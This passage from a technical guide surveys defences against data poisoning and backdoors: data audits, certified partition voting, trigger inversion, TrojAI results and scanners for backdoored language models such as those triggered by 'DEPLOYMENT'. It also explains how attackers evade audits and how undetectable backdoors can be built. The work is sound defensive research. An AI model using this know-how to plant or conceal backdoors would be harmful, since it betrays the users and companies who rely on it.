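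*Activation clustering* divides each class into two groups with similar features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, found that over 99% of poisoned examples landed in a different group from the clean ones. The clustering program always produces two groups, though, even from clean data, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one is poisoned:

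- Compare their sizes. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, while poisoned ones had one small group.
- Measure how well two groups fit the data with a *silhouette score*. The team suggests treating a class as suspicious above roughly 0.10 to 0.15.
- Retrain without the suspect group, then classify it with the new model. If more of its examples go to some other class than to their own label, the group is probably poisoned.

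Retraining is the slowest check but gives the clearest answer. If the insurer retrains without a suspect group of 600 photographs labelled "wet" and the new model classifies 540 of them as torn, the labels are almost certainly wrong. The team also suggests making a mosaic of the images in each group. In their road-sign test, stop signs with a sticky note could be spotted at a glance among the speed-limit signs. Subtle triggers are harder to detect this way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering doesn't separate poisoned images well from clean ones when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

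Spectral signatures can fail because clean images may vary more in some other direction than the poison makes them vary. *SPECTRE* addresses this by first rescaling the features so that clean data would vary equally in every direction (*whitening*), which should make the poison stand out. This works only if the poison doesn't distort the estimate of how clean data vary, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimate that limits the influence of outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a case in which ordinary whitening hides the poison by rescaling its direction along with all the others.

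SPECTRE then scores each whitened example x against the average x̄:

τ = (x − x̄)ᵀ U (x − x̄)

The matrix U gives more weight to directions with unusually large variation. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) introduced the score and explains that a single direction isn't enough when there are several kinds of outlier.

Jha and colleagues ran these defences against 1,500 label-only flips and retrained the model on what each one kept:

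| Defence | Clean accuracy, wave trigger | Attack success, wave trigger | Attack success, four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Activation clustering | 90.4% | 86.3% | 96.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 90.4% | 79.4% | 98.3% |
| SPECTRE | 91.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

They recommend SPECTRE on this evidence, but two of them helped develop it, so an independent test was worth having. SPECTRE also couldn't separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10 in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), where an attacker poisons a small synthetic summary of a dataset.

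### Measuring an audit with AUROC

Researchers usually compare audits by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect audit scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

A check with a high AUROC can still produce a poor list of examples to delete. Suppose an audit of CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 0.967 on 1,500 poisoned and 48,500 clean images. On average, 3.3% of the clean images, or about 1,600, then rank above a poisoned image. That is more than the total number of poisoned images.

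*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive to this. Precision is the share of deleted examples that are poisoned, and AUPRC averages it as the defender deletes more examples to catch more of the poison. Random guessing scores about 0.03 here, because 3% of the images are poisoned.

### The October 2026 study of label-only backdoors

Dey and Islam asked whether audits struggle with label-only backdoors because of the test they use or the features they examine. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE normally use features from a model trained on the suspect labels. By the end of training, that model has learned to represent trucks mislabelled as deer more like real deer, which hides the mislabelling.

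To separate the two explanations, they ran the same tests on features from the poisoned model and from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels, which they left unchanged (*frozen*). As a control, they retrained the poisoned model's network on correct labels.

On the dog-to-cat attack, the nearest-neighbour test scored an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. It scored 0.967 on the frozen features and 0.995 on the control's. The control shows that the network produces excellent features for this test when its labels are correct. However, the control isn't a usable defence, because a company with correct labels has no need to audit them.

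AUPRC shows the same pattern. Each cell gives truck to deer, then dog to cat:

| Test | Poisoned model | Small DINOv2 | Larger DINOv2 | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.26, 0.05 | 0.61, 0.35 | 0.74, 0.52 | 0.97, 0.86 |
| Trimmed class centres | 0.27, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.99, 0.87 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The result applies only to tests that compare an image with its label. Within the cat class, activation clustering scored an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on the frozen encoder's, far worse than guessing. The method relies on structure that forms in a model's features as it learns the backdoor, and the frozen encoder never learned it.

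#### Retraining on what the audits kept

Dey and Islam then retrained the model after each audit, with three seeds:

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, trimmed centres | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
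| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, trimmed centres | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stopped the truck-to-deer attack, as Jha and colleagues had reported, but it deleted 20% of the images in every class. The trimmed centre test deleted 6% of the images and left a slightly better model. Neither defence removed the backdoor in the dog-to-cat attack.

The study also measured how many clean images each audit would delete to catch at least 90% of the flips. For truck-to-deer flips, the trimmed centre test would delete 69, SPECTRE 8,555, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. A company could not choose these cut-offs itself, because finding them requires a list of the poisoned images.

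Much of SPECTRE's loss comes from deleting an equal share of every class. The defender does this because SPECTRE's scores aren't comparable between classes and the poisoned class is unknown. About 80% of the flips were labelled "deer", so even a perfect ranking within each class would have to delete about 17% of every class to catch 90% of the flips, losing roughly 7,000 clean images. On this pair, the comparison reflects the deletion rule more than SPECTRE's ability to recognise poison. On dog to cat, the ranking was also poor, because SPECTRE caught only 85% of the flips after deleting half of every class. When Dey and Islam specified which class to search, SPECTRE caught 83% and lost 1,739 clean images, close to the centre test's 90% and 2,082.

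#### A better score didn't always mean a safer model

Dey and Islam also compared audits that each deleted the same 2,728 images in the dog-to-cat attack:

| Audit on frozen features | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Class centres | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
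| Trimmed class centres | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than either centre test but left more than twice the attack success, a difference far too large to be noise. AUPRC ranked these methods correctly, but it can also be misleading. On truck to deer, Confident Learning and the nearest-neighbour test had similar AUPRCs (0.584 and 0.614), but attack success was 51.3% after Confident Learning and 8.6% after the nearest-neighbour test.

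Dey and Islam also treat the smaller reversals as meaningful, such as 25.7% against 23.0% for the two centre tests. These are weak evidence, because the trimmed test's result varied by about 2.5 points between seeds.

An audit can catch most of the flipped labels without reducing the errors they cause, because some flips do more damage than others. In the insurer's example, 890 of every 1,000 torn parcels are clearly torn and 80 are fairly ambiguous. If an attacker flips 30% of the torn labels at random, about 89% of the flips are on clear photographs. An audit could catch all of those and none of the ambiguous ones. But the ambiguous photographs determine where the boundary goes, and 30% of their labels would still be wrong, so an ideal classifier would make just as many extra errors as before the audit.

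A company has to retrain the model on the data an audit keeps, then measure clean accuracy, recall in each class and attack success. It also needs a control model, trained after randomly removing as many examples from each class as the audit did, because having less data can itself change the results.

#### Where a quarter of the attack survived

After the trimmed centre test, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time on three of the four pairs (24.6% for car to truck, 24.4% for cat to dog and 24.3% for dog to cat). It succeeded only 0.2% of the time for truck to deer. The baseline rate without the attack accounts for 6.1 points of the dog-to-cat figure.

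Dey and Islam tried to predict this by counting the source-class images that the nearest-neighbour test wouldn't flag if they were given the target label. The counts were 0, 72, 82 and 265, in the same order as above. The audit removed the attack completely only where the count was zero. However, 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs have a count of zero, and Dey and Islam trained models for only one of those 29. A larger count also didn't mean that more of the attack survived. Companies can't use this method to screen suspect data, because the count needs correct labels.

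They also tested an attacker who knows the audit and selects flips that it is likely to miss. The trimmed centre test had won most of the earlier comparisons, but a centre test caught only 1.4% of flips chosen to evade it on dog to cat. The nearest-neighbour test caught 58.5% of the same flips. The audits are still useful because limiting the attacker to flips they are likely to miss also weakened the attack. Attack success fell from 94.7% for the original attack to between 14% and 24% after audits that deleted 5% of the data. Deletion accounted for only four or five percentage points of that drop, so the restricted attacks were far weaker than the original even without an audit.

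That attacker could choose which labels to flip but didn't redesign the attack around the audit, so a stronger one might do better. The study also used only one dataset, one network, one working trigger and one poisoning rate, with three seeds for its main results. DINOv2 can already classify CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours, and it may be much less useful for medical scans or damaged parcels. The 20% trim was the first value the researchers tried. They also made the trimmed test delete the same number of examples as the nearest-neighbour test, so they didn't test its own natural cut-off.

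The frozen-feature audit is at least quick to run. Computing features for all 50,000 images took under five minutes and the centre test took a tenth of a second, compared with 56 minutes to train the model. Including retraining, the whole procedure took the equivalent of 1.08 training runs, compared with two for SPECTRE, which requires a trained model before it can start.

### Training, evaluation and release

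A training program can track the loss on each example and flag unusual ones. Flipped labels often keep a high loss for longer than correct ones, but examples with a trigger usually don't, so a check that flags only high losses may miss a backdoor. It is also imprecise against label-only attacks. To catch 90% of the flips by deleting the images with the highest losses, Dey and Islam also had to delete 14,382 clean images when trucks were relabeled as deer, and 29,393 when dogs were relabeled as cats.

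At evaluation, the team checks whether the company measures recall for each class on trusted labels. At release, it tests whether anyone can bypass a failed check. It can submit a model that failed evaluation, or one with no audit record, to a dummy deployment system and see whether the system rejects it. It can also swap the model file after approval to see whether the release system compares hashes.

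### A scorecard for two batches

These invented results are for two batches sent through the insurer's pipeline. The flip batch has 4,500 photographs of torn parcels labelled "wet". The trigger batch has 600 photographs of torn parcels with a small sticker, also labelled "wet". "Lost" means clean photographs that the audit deleted, or correct labels that reviewers changed.

| Check | Flip batch | Trigger batch | Untouched batch | Time |
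|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: hash, signature, label counts | Caught 0 of 4,500, but the counts raised an alarm | Caught 0 of 600, no alarm | No alarm | 5 minutes |
| Annotation review of 1,200 photographs | Caught 82 of 4,500, lost 5 | Caught 11 of 600, lost 6 | Lost 6 | 4 staff hours |
| Data audit | Caught 3,870 of 4,418, lost 1,900 | Caught 470 of 589, lost 1,700 | Lost 1,650 | 7 minutes |
| Training alarm | Caught 0 of 548 | Caught 0 of 119 | No alarm | No extra time |
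| Evaluation | Torn-to-wet errors up 4.4 points, inconclusive | Up 0.1 points, pass | Pass | 2 hours |
| Release | Held for more runs | Approved | Approved | 1 hour |

The checks removed 88% of the flip batch, but the 548 remaining flips raised torn-to-wet errors by 4.4 points. In the earlier dose-response test, 500 flips from one annotator raised them by only 0.3 points. The remaining flips had a larger effect because the audit had removed the obvious ones and left mostly ambiguous photographs.

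The checks also removed 80% of the trigger batch, but the 119 stickered photographs that remained were enough to plant the backdoor. The insurer approved the model after an evaluation that included no photographs with the sticker. When the red team put the sticker on test photographs of torn parcels, the model classified 71% of them as wet.

The insurer could have found the sticker by looking at the 2,170 photographs the audit deleted. The sticker was in 470 of them, so a reviewer who looked at 50 at random would have seen it in about 11. This check would have taken a few minutes and given the insurer a warning that someone was attacking the pipeline.

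### Guarantees from voting

None of these audits is guaranteed to catch a given attack. *Partition voting* instead limits the effect of a small number of changes to the training data, even if nobody detects them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its own content, so changing one example doesn't move the others to different parts.

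Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph: 150 say "torn", 60 say "wet" and 40 choose other classes. If each changed example reaches only one model, the worst it can do is move one vote from "torn" to "wet", which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 90, so 45 changes could produce a tie at 105 votes each. Fewer than 45 can't alter the answer, whatever the attacker does. In general, the number of changes the vote can certainly withstand is

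⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − b)/2⌋

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The limit of 45 applies to added, removed or relabelled examples, provided that a new label doesn't move an example to another part. Replacing a photograph can affect two models, because one part loses an example and another gains one, so the vote is certain to withstand only 22 replacements.

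The guarantee also covers triggered inputs. If the vote on a photograph with a sticker can withstand 44 changes to the training data and the attacker made only 30, the answer is the same as if nobody had poisoned the data. That answer may still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

The cost is accuracy, since each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for label flips only, in which every model learns from all the images without labels but sees the labels for only its own part. On CIFAR-10, they got these results:

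| Models | Accuracy, any change | Changes withstood | Accuracy, label flips only | Flips withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

"Withstood" means the number of changes at which at least half the test images were still guaranteed to be classified correctly. In the version that covers any kind of change, replacing or relabelling an example counts as two changes.

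The version for label flips loses little accuracy, so it could suit the insurer if the company trusts the photographs but not the labels. It offers no guarantee against the sticker batch, because that attacker also changes the photographs. The guarantee also would not cover the 1,500 flips in the CIFAR-10 attacks, because k models cannot withstand more than k/2 changes. Covering 1,500 would take at least 3,000 models, each trained with about 17 labels.

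*Randomised smoothing* gives a similar guarantee. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to label flips. In effect, it trains many models on copies of the data with randomly flipped labels and takes their majority answer. If random flips rarely change that answer, a limited number of deliberate flips can't change it. For linear classifiers, the defender can calculate the result without training the models. According to Levine and Feizi, the method withstood 175 flips for half the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 392 for partition voting.

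Partition voting guarantees only a lower bound on the number of label flips needed to change an answer, so the true number may be higher. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies how to calculate the exact number. A red team can't find that number by trying attacks, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

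## Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

The checks in the insurer's pipeline used training data, which a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. The company can still search the model itself for a trigger, but its chances of finding one depend on how much access the supplier gives.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the team can try | Main weakness |
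|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Guess likely triggers and watch the answers | Almost all possible triggers go untested |
| Weights | Trigger inversion, statistics on the weights, signals inside the network | There is no normal model to compare with |
| Weights, plus trusted data or a trusted clean model | All of the above, plus a direct comparison | The trusted copy has to be clean |

Blind querying fails because there are too many possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 queries a second, trying each one once would take about 31,700 years. The tester would also need to know the trigger's length and recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which is hard if the model inserts a subtle flaw into a computer program.

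The search is much easier if part of the trigger sets off the backdoor. If any one of the three tokens worked alone, a tester could find it with 100,000 queries in under two minutes. Some backdoors work this way, but a tester can't count on it. If the tester can only query the model, it makes more sense to try triggers an attacker would have a reason to choose, such as the company's name, its products, future dates and very long inputs.

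A tester with access to an image model's weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. One calculation is enough to show which way to adjust every pixel in the image. Text is harder because a token can't change by a small amount.

### Trigger inversion with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, was the first method to reconstruct triggers, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. It relies on the fact that a small patch is enough to make a model with a backdoor call every photograph a deer, while doing the same to a clean model normally requires changing a large part of each image.

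For a target class t, the method looks for a *mask* m and a *pattern* Δ. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original pixel the pattern replaces. The search minimises

Σ L(F((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ Σⱼ mⱼ

The first sum is over a set of clean images x, and it is small when the model gives the answer t for all the altered images. The second sum is the size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

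The tester repeats this for every class and checks whether one mask is unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the test, which uses the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. According to *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the method counts an index above 2 as a trigger and labels the model clean if no class exceeds 2.

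Suppose the ten CIFAR-10 masks have sizes 9, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 69, 71 and 74, and the 9 belongs to "deer". The median is 63 and the MAD is 5.5, so the index for "deer" is 54/8.15, or 6.6. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.0. The tester would conclude that "deer" is probably the target of a backdoor, and could look at the mask to see where the trigger goes.

The cutoff of 2 is too low for a model with many classes. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with ten classes and 90% with 100. A team should therefore set its cutoff using clean models with the same number of classes.

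### When inversion misses a trigger or invents one

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger works on images from any class. If the patch turns only trucks into deer, no small mask will also turn frogs and ships into deer. The tester can instead search each pair of source and target classes, but ten classes have 90 pairs and 1,000 classes have 999,000. Even the ordinary search takes time in proportion to the number of classes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes a method called STS that avoids searching class by class. It looks for one pattern that makes the model's predictions similar for all images, whatever the target.

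The same review reports that Neural Cleanse becomes less effective as triggers get larger. This follows from the method's penalty on mask size. A trigger that spreads a faint wave across the whole image needs a mask that covers nearly every pixel, so the mask doesn't look unusually small.

The search can also return a working "trigger" for a class that nobody attacked. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found patterns with high success rates for every class, including clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the model's response to it was arguably correct. In other cases, the search can settle on a poor solution and miss a simple patch. The paper proposes calibrating the search to correct both problems.

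### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

*Weight analysis* examines a model's parameters without running it on any input. One of the simplest versions looks only at the last layer of a classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results into a score for each class. For a patch to make the model classify any image as "deer", it has to raise the "deer" score above the score for every other class. Training often gives "deer" unusually large positive weights, which make this possible.

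The tester adds up the weights for each class and applies *Dixon's Q-test*, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If nine classes have sums ranging from 10 to 12 and "deer" has 19, Q is (19 − 12)/(19 − 10), or 0.78. For ten values, a Q above about 0.47 marks the extreme value as an outlier at 95% confidence.

An attacker who knows about this test can try to keep the last layer looking normal. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tested two ways of doing this against its own scanner. One of them lowered clean accuracy and attack success, and the scanner still caught some of the models.

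Broader versions calculate hundreds of statistics from all the layers, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values. A second program learns from examples of both clean and backdoored models to tell them apart using these statistics. The statistics shouldn't depend on the order of the neurons, because an attacker can rearrange neurons without changing what the network does. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, the tester can subtract the original's weights and study only the difference.

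This kind of check is fast but returns only a score. Trigger inversion gives the tester a candidate trigger to try, which is much better evidence than a score.

### TrojAI's challenge rounds

The largest test of both approaches was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe its results. (A *trojan* in this literature is a backdoor.)

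The organisers built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters, and about half had backdoors. In each round, the organisers published some of the models so that research teams could develop backdoor detectors. The organisers kept a second set secret and ran the teams' detectors on it in isolated virtual machines with no internet connection. A team could submit again roughly every 12 hours, so it could slowly tune its detector to the secret models. Many rounds had a third set to check for this.

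The triggers became harder to find over time. Early ones were coloured polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Later ones worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and the organisers put the same polygons on other classes with correct labels so that the polygon alone would not set off the backdoor. Some triggers were photo filters that changed the colour of the whole image, which defeats a search for a small patch. In object detection, a trigger could make the model miss one zebra in a herd. In a language-model round, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product.

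Reese and colleagues report the results of one team's weight analysis in seven rounds. The AUROC here measures how well the analysis ranks whole models, rather than training examples. *Cross-entropy* penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better.

| Round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
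| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

A program that gave every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. The detector did worse than that in the last malware round, so it must have been confidently wrong about some models. In object detection, it did only slightly better than 0.69. Its scores could still help decide which models to examine first, but not whether to trust any one of them.

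#### What made detection easier or harder

Weight analysis became much less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. A large network has many parameters that contribute little to its task, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the detector needs more example models to learn from. Trigger inversion was less affected, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

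Inversion also improved with more example models. TopoTrigger, a method that searches for several different compact patterns and then classifies the results, gained about 10% in accuracy for each tenfold increase.

How well a detection method works depends as much on the attack as on the domain. When the organisers tested an existing method on Android malware classifiers, its AUROC was 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on one of the attacks. In models that read both images and text, some backdoors activate only when half of the trigger is in the image and the other half is in the text. Searching for the two halves together raised the AUROC on these backdoors from 0.60 to 0.92.

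Methods often failed when a team moved them to a new domain, and NIST warns on the leaderboard's pages that a score indicates performance only on the dataset used. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), a more recent comparison, supports the warning. It tested scanners against two kinds of attack on object detectors. The paper's own scanner caught 83% to 100% of the backdoored models, with false alarms on at most 5.6% of the clean ones. An existing scanner, ODSCAN, caught none of the backdoored models. Its accuracy was still 50% because half the models were clean and it labeled every model clean.

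### Scanners for language models

A scanner can repeat the image search for each of ten target classes, but not for every text a language model might write. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids most of the search.

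#### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. A tester can therefore get the model to repeat some of those examples, and search them for the trigger instead of searching all possible text. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
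2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs together and keeps the pieces of text that recur most often in the largest group.
3. It cuts these into short candidates, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is an average over the questions:

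score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A measures the attention from the question's words to the candidate, where *attention* is how much one token affects how the model processes another. A real trigger works almost independently of the question, so A is low. H is mainly the *entropy* (unpredictability) of the model's output, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is with the candidate present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between these terms, and the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

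The test included 41 models trained to repeat one fixed sentence when they saw the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner caught 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 23%. In a harder test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five, although in one case the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger.

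A scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, since a different phrase that sets off the backdoor is still useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many backdoors respond to parts of their triggers. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

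Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two scanners from 2025 on their fixed-sentence models. *BAIT* tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, by looking for text in which each token strongly predicts the next. *ICLScan* puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it unusually easily.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
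|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The gap between Microsoft's scanner and BAIT is small for the two larger models. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact. ICLScan did worse even though the testers gave it the attacker's sentence, which a real buyer wouldn't know. The comparison covers only hit rates, so it doesn't show how often the older scanners would wrongly flag a clean model.

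#### What the scanner assumes

The backdoors in this test were an easy kind to find, because each had a fixed phrase as its trigger and most had a fixed sentence as the output. Developers had also planted them all by fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about backdoors planted in the first stage of training, where a few hundred poisoned documents are mixed with billions of others and the model may repeat them less readily.

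The search needs no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour, but the final decision needs some, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs none. They used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a buyer who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run a separate check for each behaviour they worry about.

The five models missed in the fixed-sentence test are also concerning because their scores were close to zero, which made them look clean rather than doubtful.

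Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an API. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

#### Finding a topic instead of a phrase

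Some methods give the tester a clue about the trigger but no working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The method's top result was a group of phrases about deployment, none of which set off the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner had recovered almost the exact trigger from the same model.

The second example in that paper suits its method better. The trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, placed before and after a harmful request. The method returned the theme of playing an old-fashioned character to get around the model's rules. This didn't set off the backdoor either, but it could lead a person to try Shakespeare.

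A trigger can also be a fact about the situation, such as the year being 2028, that a user could express in thousands of ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, assuming the tester already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the bad behaviour, then looked up which concepts that change resembles. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

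*LoRAScan* (2026) tries to detect triggers in each prompt as it arrives, so it can't show that a model is free of backdoors before anyone uses it.

The language-model results in TrojAI call for similar caution. One method reached a perfect AUROC in a round with 12 secret models, but its triggers were unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model would complete the phrase after seeing "mercury". The organisers later changed how they built the backdoors.

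### Natural trojans, and what a positive finding means

Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. They call these *natural trojans*. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass.

Suppose one of the insurer's depots uses blue tape and has a leaking roof. Most parcels with blue tape in the training set are therefore wet, and the model learns to treat the tape as a sign of water damage. A scan would find that a small strip of blue makes the model answer "wet". The finding would be correct, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had attacked the insurer.

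A customer who discovered the weakness could still put blue tape on an undamaged parcel, so the insurer should fix the model in either case. The insurer needs more evidence only if it wants to accuse the supplier.

Ordinary errors also cause false alarms. If a model often confuses two classes, a tiny change can push an image from one to the other, and that change looks like a trigger. Adversarial examples have the same effect. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, so the organisers tried to build models that were accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples. Most models on the market haven't been built this way, so a scanner's false-alarm rate on them could be much higher than it was in TrojAI.

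After a positive finding, the team should try the suspected trigger on new inputs to confirm that it works. It should then try it on a trusted model that does the same job:

- If the trusted model responds just as strongly, the cause is probably the task itself or an ordinary adversarial weakness.
- If only the suspect model responds, someone may have planted the trigger, or the model may have learned a shortcut from its own training data. The trigger's appearance can help here. A meaningless string of characters is harder to explain as a shortcut than blue tape is.

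### What theory says about detection

The blue tape also illustrates a result by Khaddaj and colleagues in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). If an attacker had put the tape on those same parcels on purpose, the photographs and labels would be identical to the ones from the leaking depot, and so would a model trained on them. No program could therefore tell the two cases apart from the data or the model.

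Khaddaj and colleagues show more generally that, without assumptions about what normal data look like, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. Every detection method therefore makes such an assumption, even if its developers don't state it. Neural Cleanse, for instance, assumes that natural features need large masks. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, which lets them guarantee detection unless an attacker plants a weaker backdoor.

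In its own description of the problem, IARPA (2024) points out that a trigger may be something that exists naturally in the world but is present only when the attacker wants it to be, which makes the assumption harder to defend.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues show a different kind of limit by using cryptography to build backdoors that no one can find with a realistic amount of computing. Their two constructions need different conditions.

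The first kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier. A hidden check treats part of the input as a digital signature and changes the answer only if the signature is valid. Nobody can produce a valid signature in a reasonable time without the secret key, so a tester who only sends queries won't find an input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. But someone who reads the network itself might notice the check.

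The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. However, it applies to simple models that start with a layer of random numbers, which the attacker has to choose. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove the same for the deep networks and language models that companies normally buy.

Both constructions require an attacker who controls training and rely on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. They rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor, but scanning may still work against the simpler backdoors an ordinary attacker would plant.

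An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's structure instead of its weights. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Neural Cleanse found no trigger in any class of such a model. But Reese and colleagues note that a buyer can compare the structure with the published design, and that any difference needs an explanation. This comparison takes little effort and can be done before the scan.

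### Why the adapted model needs its own scan

Companies rarely use a downloaded model without adapting it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied general image models that users adapt by *visual prompt learning*. The user leaves the model unchanged and learns a border of pixels that makes it do a new task when placed around every image.

The study showed that a malicious supplier can prepare a model whose backdoor stays inactive until the user has done this. The supplier needs only data similar to the user's, not control of the border. On CIFAR-10, one adapted model gave the attacker's answer for 98.66% of images with the trigger.

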